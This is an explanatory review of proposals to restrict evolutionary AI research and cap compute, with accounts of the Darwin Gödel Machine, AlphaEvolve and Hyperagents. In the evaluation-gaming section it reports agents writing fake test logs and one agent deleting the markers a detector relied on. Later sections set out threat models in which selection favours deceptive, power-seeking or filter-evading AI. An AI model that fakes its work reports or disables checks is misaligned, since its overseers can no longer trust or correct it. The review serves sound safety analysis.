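# Restricting Open-Ended Evolutionary AI Research and Capping Compute per Person

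## What the two controls are and the terms they use

Open-ended evolutionary AI is a way of developing artificial intelligence by repeatedly varying, selecting and copying systems in a population, with no fixed final goal, so that new kinds of behaviour keep appearing. A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the computing power a person or organisation may hold or use. Some researchers who fear a loss of human control over AI want governments to restrict how AI systems reproduce and evolve. Others want a compute ceiling, and want authorities to track specialised chips to check compliance.

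The fullest recent statement of the evolutionary worry is a paper that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in April 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists and Steels is an AI researcher. They discuss "evolvable AI" (eAI), meaning AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they propose to "gate replication" (require a human decision before AI systems are copied), to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, put the demand about copying more strongly in its announcement, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, insisting that human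 control over AI reproduction has to be centralised, "absolute and complete". A restriction on the research itself would go further than a rule about copying, since it would also cover experiments that never leave a laboratory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. On the book's website, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they agree that they are and say they also advocate a research ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the same institute, includes both measures. It would prohibit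 research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It does not single out evolutionary methods, but the ban would cover evolutionary work that produced more capable general systems.

### Evolution outside biology

Evolution by natural selection can occur without DNA or cells. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to the *PNAS* paper, lists the ingredients as replication, heredity, variation and selection.

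A chain letter involves copying, variation, inheritance and selection. Suppose a letter asks each reader to write out five copies and post them to friends. When readers do this, that is copying. Some change the wording, and one adds a line promising bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, which is variation. The next readers copy the changed text, including the threat, which is inheritance. If frightened readers post more copies than amused ones, letters with the threat spread at the expense of letters without it, which is selection. After enough rounds, most of the letters contain a threat, although nobody planned that result. If every reader had written a new letter from scratch, no changes would have been passed on and the threat would not have spread.

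In AI, one generation may pass on to the next a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or something lighter. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) among the things that can persist and be inherited. Variation can come from rewriting any of these, merging two models, or fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Selection can come from a benchmark score, sales, or success at evading shutdown. Rana and Singh would have developers of powerful systems keep lineage records, which are logs of which variant came from which and what changed.

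Whether current AI already evolves depends on how strictly one reads the conditions for evolution. *The evolution of AI* (2026), an article in Open Forum, reads them loosely and concludes that modern systems meet them, because people copy models, the copies differ, and people reuse the ones that perform well. On that reading, most of the AI industry is an evolutionary process, and a restriction on evolutionary AI would cover nearly all AI work. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use their term only for something narrower, which they expect to emerge soon.

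### Open-endedness

Selection can also work toward a target and then stop, as in a program that breeds delivery routes until it can't find a shorter one. Such a program is evolutionary but not open-ended, because an open-ended process keeps producing things worth looking at.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, gives a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything, including designs, programs and game strategies. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

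Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ when the observer has seen the sequence only up to time $t$. Novelty requires that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead one looks, some still later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability requires that

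$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better than one who has seen less.

An open-ended system must meet both conditions, because each rules out cases that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable, because a viewer soon knows all there is to know about the static, but after that it shows nothing new. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch surprises the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

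Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, while a superintelligent alien might understand them at once and find nothing new. For a student of aerospace engineering, the machine is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. They call it open-ended only over about a month of training, because its novelty levels off after that.

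This definition does not require populations or breeding. Hughes and colleagues deliberately dropped an earlier requirement that an open-ended process be evolutionary, and their leading example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that became stronger than the best human Go players by playing against itself. The link to evolution is historical. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), who adopt the same definition in *Position*, write that open-ended AI grew out of evolutionary search and quality-diversity methods, which collect many different good solutions instead of a single best one, and that more recent systems use large language models to generate and judge the variants. Open-ended evolutionary AI is both open-ended and evolutionary. A rule against all open-ended systems would also cover AlphaGo, and one against all evolutionary methods would also cover the delivery-route program.

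### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry divide the evolution of AI by who controls reproduction. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and decide which systems to copy, as farmers did with cattle and wheat. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves in an open environment, and the ones that spread best become common without anyone choosing them. The chain letter is an example of the ecosystem scenario. If one printer made all the copies and printed only the versions he approved of, this would be a breeder scenario, and the threat would spread only if he approved of it.

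The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes nearly the same distinction in different terms in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He describes selection by people with foresight as domestication, which can favour docile and obedient systems, and an AI that reproduces on its own as feral. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had argued earlier that the difference is one of degree, and that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent planning. Software that a laboratory leaves to generate, score and copy its own variants overnight falls somewhere between the two, because humans wrote the scoring rule and can switch the machine off, but no human looked at most of the choices.

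Both sides regard an uncontrolled AI ecosystem as dangerous, but they disagree about whether human control over breeding can keep AI safe. Boudry thinks that deliberate selection can keep AI tame and that the uncontrolled, or feral, scenario is still some way off. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, and that a system bred for ability may acquire the means to copy itself, which would turn controlled breeding into the feral scenario. They want regulation immediately.

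### Compute and its units

Compute is short for computing power. Regulators are interested in it because AI developers now use far more of it than they used to. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* reports that the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures how much computation a job took, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware works. The two terms look almost identical in print but differ as distance differs from speed.

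Computing speed is often measured against the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for AI. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning each number is stored in sixteen binary digits. At full speed, one H100 performs about $8.5\times10^{19}$ operations a day. A job of $10^{22}$ FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 117 days, or 117 H100s one day if they could share the work perfectly. Real jobs take longer because they run well below full speed.

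Chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers. If a regulator converted everything to 16-bit operations, a developer could make a job appear smaller than its raw count by running it in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher.

A limit can be set in FLOP or FLOP/s, depending on what the regulator wants to limit. Training, the process that produces a model, has an end, so a total in FLOP suits it. Running a finished model, called inference, can go on indefinitely, so a rate in FLOP/s makes more sense. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example that combines a FLOP limit on training with a FLOP/s limit on inference. A limit on hardware also indirectly limits totals, since somebody with few chips would need years to complete a very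 large job.

### Ceiling, threshold and tracking

Writers on AI policy use "cap", "limit" and "threshold" almost interchangeably, although the rules they describe impose very different burdens. A ceiling is a level that nobody may exceed. A developer who crosses a threshold may continue, but has to report the work, accept monitoring or obtain approval. Tracking means keeping a record of who holds which chips and where, and in stricter versions, of what the chips are doing, but it doesn't by itself forbid anything.

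In road traffic, a speed limit is a ceiling, the weight above which a lorry needs a special permit is a threshold, and number plates are a form of tracking. A country can require number plates without setting a speed limit, but it would struggle to enforce a limit without them.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, clearly separates a ceiling from a threshold. It proposes a global cap on the compute that may go into an AI system and, at a lower level, a threshold above which companies would have to produce evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues propose the same structure with more confusing labels. Their "Strict Threshold" is a ceiling, because they would prohibit training above it. Their "Monitored Threshold", a hundred times lower, is a threshold in the ordinary sense, because training above it would require prior approval and inspectors on site. A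 separate article of their draft covers tracking. Governments would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every large cluster, update the register at least every 90 days, and give notice before moving any chips.

Tracking also makes up most of the chip regulation in Plan A, a proposed US–Chinese arrangement that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with the government and allow inspections. The plan also caps compute, but the cap applies to companies that develop AI. Owners of ordinary laptops and phones would not need a licence.

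### What "per person" means

The published proposals for "a cap on compute per person" differ in what the limit applies to. None would entitle everyone on Earth to the same amount, although the phrase suggests this.

Yudkowsky and Soares would apply the compute cap to individuals, making it illegal for a person to own more than, "say", eight unmonitored H100s. The limit is on unmonitored chips, and it leaves open whether the same person could own more under supervision.

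Scher and colleagues apply the limit to a collection of chips, whoever owns them. Any set with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or the corresponding amount of memory, would have to be housed in a facility that its government has declared to the treaty body. Chips count as one set if they share a location, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Two friends who each put ten H100s in the same basement would have to declare them, but one person with ten in Lisbon and ten in Oslo, unconnected, would not, unless the owner had split them up to escape the rule. The limit therefore applies per site or per network, and it affects individuals only because few of them could afford to exceed it.

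"Compute per person" could also mean a budget for each developer. The closest proposal is in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative ideas for American law. One idea would require a leading AI company to use at least, for example, 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. These are shares of the company's total, so a company with twice the compute would have twice the research budget. They apply to each company as a whole and give individual researchers no allowance.

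None of these proposals would divide the world's compute equally among its people, and no published plan to do so has come to light. Plan A comes closest, but it would share compute among countries, with middle powers receiving a portion in return for joining. The "person" in a per-person cap is therefore best read as a holder of chips, who may be an individual, a company or the operator of a particular building.

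### Why the two controls are proposed together

Scher and colleagues reason that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so if only one is limited, progress can continue through the other. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as algorithms become more efficient. At that rate, developers could build stronger systems every year under a fixed compute ceiling unless the research behind the efficiency gains stopped. A ceiling also limits how many variants a developer can try in an evolutionary search, because running and scoring each one uses compute.

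## How evolutionary AI systems are built and what they have achieved

In the best-known recent evolutionary systems, a large language model writes the variants, which are computer programs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. They had it repeatedly rewrite its own code and kept the versions that still worked. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a related method to search for better algorithms.

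### The loop

Systems of this kind repeat a short series of steps:

1. Put one working program into an archive, together with its score on a set of test tasks.
2. Choose a parent from the archive.
3. Have a language model change the parent's code, or its prompt (the written instructions that the model receives). The changed copy is the child.
4. Run the child on the test tasks and record its score.
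5. If the child is good enough to keep, add it to the archive.
6. Return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The child program inherits everything the language model did not change. Selection occurs because programs with better scores become parents more often and some children never enter the archive.

A search that keeps only the best program so far gets stuck when every small change to that program makes it worse. A search with an archive can go back and start again from an older program. Researchers call an archived program a stepping stone if its score is unimpressive but its descendants can build on something in it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent, in rounds 4 and 56. If the system had kept only improvements, that line would have ended in round 4.

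An archive can't keep a process open-ended indefinitely if the tasks stay the same, because once an agent solves them all, there is no further improvement to select for. Some designs therefore change the tasks too. POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, generated increasingly complex learning environments along with agents that could handle them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks alongside the agents, "as in true open-ended processes", and so concede that their own system is not fully open-ended.

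### Where the idea came from

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), open-endedness research began in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. The aim was to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution inside a computer. Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, turned open-endedness into a research programme for AI in 2019. His paper *AI-GAs* proposed "AI-generating algorithms" as an alternative to designing general AI by hand. Such an algorithm would itself search for the network architecture, the learning rule and the training environments. Clune is also a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which automates much less because it leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

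The "Gödel" in the name goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2003 described a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. Nobody could build a practical one, because such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems. Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead of requiring a proof.

Language models made it practical to evolve code. Earlier evolutionary programs often mutated code at random, which usually broke it. *Evolution through Large Models* (2023), by Lehman and colleagues, used a language model trained on code to propose the changes, and the systems described here do the same.

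### Inside the Darwin Gödel Machine

A child agent in this system inherits a folder of Python code that contains the agent's tools, its prompts and the order in which it does things. Every agent in the main experiment runs on the same language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights do not change. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and it could edit a file only by overwriting the whole file.

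The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its test tasks and has $n$ children that can still edit code, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to about 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's. As a result, the search keeps returning to lines it has neglected.

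Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code. Because o1 is also given the hidden tests for the failed task, answers could leak into the child. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

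The system scored agents on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which uses programming exercises in several languages. Each new agent first tried ten tasks, and only those that could still edit code went on to more. In the SWE-bench run, about half of the new agents passed this check. The system ran for 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round, so the best agent at the end had fewer than 80 ancestors.

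Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The scores below are for the best agent after 80 rounds, on a subset of each benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
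| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made a larger difference than self-modification. Without the archive, the system barely improved, because one bad change handicapped every later agent. When the starting agent wrote all the changes, so that there was no self-modification, the system still made about two thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench. Even the remaining third may not come entirely from self-modification, because all versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

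The Polyglot figure of 38 per cent also overstates the agent's ability, because the search selected the agent that did best on those 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The result does seem repeatable, though, since three runs on the Polyglot subset averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

A human programmer might have made most of the changes. Agents gained the ability to view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage of text. One change made the agent check its answer and try again if it had edited nothing except test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

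How much these improvements helped other models varied from case to case. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of a set of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent evolved on Polyglot lost nearly all its advantage when run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8 per cent on that benchmark against 35.6 per cent for the starting agent.

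The best agent roughly matched the strongest open-source coding agent whose result the SWE-bench team had checked. Human programmers had designed that agent, and it solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks. The best commercial systems of early 2025 still performed better than both. The run took about two weeks, and much of the money went on scoring. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost about $5, so testing 80 agents on Polyglot would cost about $400, plus the cost of writing the agents.

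### How it gamed its own evaluation

Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by the Japanese company that took part in the research, describes an agent that was supposed to check its code with unit tests, short programs that each test one part of a larger program. The agent instead wrote a fake log showing that the tests had run and passed. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. This habit may not have come from evolution, since Zhang and colleagues found that the underlying Claude model tended to make up tool use whenever its input became very long.

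In a separate run of 150 rounds, the researchers tried to breed out the habit of imitating tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote a special marker into the record. If such markers appeared in the model's ordinary prose, the model was only imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of a maximum of 2, after its line had developed better records of tool use and ways of deleting invented output.

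Another agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Without markers, the detector flagged nothing, even though the model could still invent tool use.

The second cheat does matter for selection, because the scoring rule ranked the agent that had disabled the detector above the one that had partly solved the problem. Anyone selecting by score would have chosen the cheater. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible. One run on three tasks can't establish how common it would be elsewhere. The episode can also be explained without any intent to deceive, since a change only had to raise the score to be favored.

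Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it could not alter the host computer. They limited each agent's running time and network access, and allowed it to modify only its own Python code. They also monitored the changes and kept a complete lineage record. The sandbox did not prevent the cheating, which took place inside it. The researchers found the missing markers afterwards by searching the lineage record. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, and write that their experiments were never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be.

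### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs that solve a problem set by the user. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the user supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. Google's Gemini models write new versions, and the evaluator runs and ranks them. Only correct programs near the top return to the database, although the ranking also gives some weight to variety. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less selective and keeps any agent that can still edit code.

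The two systems also evolve different things. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents, and an agent chosen as a parent writes the next changes, so an improved agent may be better at improving agents. AlphaEvolve might evolve a rule for assigning jobs to computers, but that rule doesn't write the next version. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also gives each search a fixed target. Although the system is evolutionary, a single run is more like searching for a shorter delivery route than an open-ended process.

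Its results are nevertheless more useful than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and outsiders can check the mathematical ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. The company also tried the system on more than 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in about three quarters of them and found a better one in about a fifth. One problem was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593.

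Other results concern Google's own computers, and the only evidence for them is the company's account. Google DeepMind says that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also says that AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations in Gemini by 23 per cent, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, it is in a sense helping to train its successor, though the process is slow, the gain is small, and Google's engineers decide what to adopt.

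A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in many more fields. The company says the system improved a program that corrects mistakes in DNA sequencing, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It also helped a trained model find workable solutions to a planning problem for electricity grids in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. Google regularly uses the system in designing its next AI chips. The company selected these successes and didn't report how many attempts failed.

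These results also took substantial human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They discovered hidden constraints only when the system returned solutions they couldn't use, and then adjusted the goal.

Developers outside Google have reproduced the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The system also gets strong results for its cost with models whose weights anyone can download. Its developers could not run AlphaEvolve under the same conditions, so the comparison relies on Google's published figures. Even so, this kind of search does not appear to require a secret method or a proprietary model.

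### The successors of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine is limited outside programming because it assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when both involve writing code, but getting better at writing poetry would not necessarily make an agent a better programmer. People also wrote the fixed procedure that determines what the agent should improve, and they designed it for coding.

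In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let that procedure evolve too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The archive and the method of choosing parents are largely unchanged.

This brought no advantage on coding. The new system improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, comparable to the original's improvement from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came on other tasks, including predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot, which are formulas that score the robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

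| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Original, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

These are median scores over five runs, on tasks that the agents had not seen during the search. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. An existing hand-built reviewing agent, which scored 0.630, is a more informative comparison. Hyperagents also had higher medians than the hand-adapted version of the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that the system can replace the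 human labour of adapting it to a new task, and weaker evidence that it does this better than people.

In the robot test, the hand-adapted version often produced rewards that made the robot stand tall, while the hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that made it jump, which raises its body higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the skill of improving agents carries over from one subject to another. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run. The evolved ones produced substantially better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had acquired a memory that persisted between rounds and a way of tracking which changes had helped,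 among other things. This is the clearest evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the process speeding up without limit, noting that the models, tasks and scoring were all fixed.

Other successors change how the population produces new agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This would favour an agent with a mediocre score if its descendants did well. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience with one another. *Hyperagents* has more informative results because it separates the archive's contribution from that of self-modification and tests both on unfamiliar tasks.

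### Which steps humans still control

In all three main systems, people set up the loop but do not approve each variant before the system makes the next one from it.

| Step | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Researchers | User | Researchers |
| Deciding what to change | o1, following a fixed human-written prompt | Gemini, following the user's instructions | The evolving meta agent |
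| Choosing parents | Fixed formula | Fixed search method | Fixed formula in the main experiments |
| Scoring | Fixed benchmark | User's evaluator | Fixed benchmarks |
| Underlying language model | Frozen | Trained separately by Google | Frozen |

All three are breeder scenarios in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's terms, since humans wrote the selection criteria and the systems copy themselves only inside a program that humans started. Humans control them almost entirely through the scoring rule and the code around it. The agent that removed its markers got past the scoring rule without changing the surrounding code.

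Researchers kept these steps fixed mainly for practical reasons rather than for safety. Zhang and colleagues did not let the Darwin Gödel Machine modify its archive or parent selection because evolving them too would have needed far more computing power. They left retraining the language model to future work for a similar reason. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues fixed parent selection to measure the effect of self-modification separately, but they also report preliminary experiments in which the system modifies parent selection. Sakana AI has since founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, which means building AI that improves its own ability to improve. According to Riethmüller's *AIs that program themselves*, the laboratory wants AI systems to optimise their own development from architecture through training to evaluation, which would include the scoring.

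## Why selection could produce AI that resists human control

An evolutionary search multiplies whatever does well under its scoring rule, even if the people who wrote the rule wanted something else. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the code that was supposed to catch its mistakes. Some researchers fear that over many generations this kind of selection would favour AI systems that people cannot correct or switch off, even if nobody meant to build them.

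Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set out this fear in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?*, their 2025 response to him, he starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Competing AI products meet all three. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments under competitive pressure will hand more and more decisions to whichever AI agents work best, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives and between individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either relationship would exist between humans and AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking.

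*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors is selfish in this sense because it leaves people with less control, even if it has no desire for power and is doing exactly what its users asked.

Hendrycks treats selective breeding and natural selection the same way because both satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish the two and make a different argument about each.

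### When humans choose which systems to copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI developers can't assume they will keep control of AI just because farmers have bred cattle and wheat for thousands of years without losing control of either. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their argument, breeders selected animals and plants for traits that had no bearing on who controlled their reproduction. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, doesn't make it better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people control other animals largely by being cleverer than they are. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three write that this selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

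In their later reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that usefulness conflicts with controllability. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control but slow and tiresome to use. A developer who keeps the more useful of two agents may therefore keep the one that asks permission less often.

An imperfect safety measure also selects for systems that can get past it. The institute compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose a safety filter removes 90 per cent of ordinary variants but only 10 per cent of those with a certain inherited trait. If 1 per cent of variants have the trait at first, their share rises to 8 per cent after one round of filtering, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. The proportion of all variants that the filter stops would fall from 89 per cent in the first round to about 20 per cent in the fourth. The institute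 therefore insists that control over reproduction be complete.

Developers are not the only people who select AI systems. In another passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that AI a firm has selected for docility may still lose that docility later. After release, platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and attackers may favour versions good at attacking.

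### A worked example

Quantitative geneticists use the multivariate breeder's equation to calculate what happens to one trait when breeders select for another:

$$\Delta\bar z = G\beta.$$

Here $\Delta\bar z$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and $\beta$ lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. $G$ is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much each trait varies. The other entries are covariances, and a covariance is negative when individuals with more of one trait tend to have less of the other.

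The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Let the two traits be capability and controllability, each with a variance of 1, so that the units are standard deviations, and let their covariance be −0.4. If developers apply selection of 0.5 to capability and ignore controllability, then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

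Capability rises by 0.5 in each generation and controllability falls by 0.2, although nobody selected against it. If $G$ stayed the same for ten generations, the average system would be two standard deviations less controllable than at the start. Assuming controllability is normally distributed, the average system would then be less controllable than about 98 per cent of the first generation.

Developers can stop the decline by also applying selection of 0.2 to controllability:

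$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Controllability now holds steady, but a careful developer's gain in capability drops to 0.42 units per generation, 16 per cent less than a careless competitor's. After ten generations, the careful developer's systems have improved by 4.2 units, compared with 5 for the competitor's.

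The result depends on the sign of the covariance. If it were zero, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it roughly was for milk yield, selection for capability would not change controllability. If it were +0.4, the same selection would make systems more controllable, which could happen if more capable systems understood instructions better. Boudry gives the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades and which have not become harder to control. But skill at writing code or persuading people could help a system get around its operator in a way that skill at chess mostly can't. Nobody appears to have measured the covariance for general AI systems.

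The equation also suits traits that change by many small inherited steps. Boudry and Friederich note that AI may instead change in large leaps, when designers replace whole components. A single edit could then remove or restore a control. The example shows how selection for one trait can erode another, but it can't predict how fast this would happen in practice.

### Faults that tests miss

Developers can only select against faults they find. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to evaluate complex evolving systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, and that such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

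Suppose a variant has a dangerous fault that shows itself once in 100,000 runs on average. The chance that 10,000 test runs all go well is

$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.905,$$

so the variant passes about 90 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault even once, the developer would need about 300,000 runs. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 for 60 test tasks, 300,000 runs would cost about $1.75 million for each variant, and a search may produce dozens or thousands of variants. Yet if customers ran the finished system ten million times a day, the fault would appear about a hundred times a day.

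This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that tests resemble real use. If a fault appears only in conditions that the tests leave out, extra runs will not reveal it.

### When AI systems copy themselves

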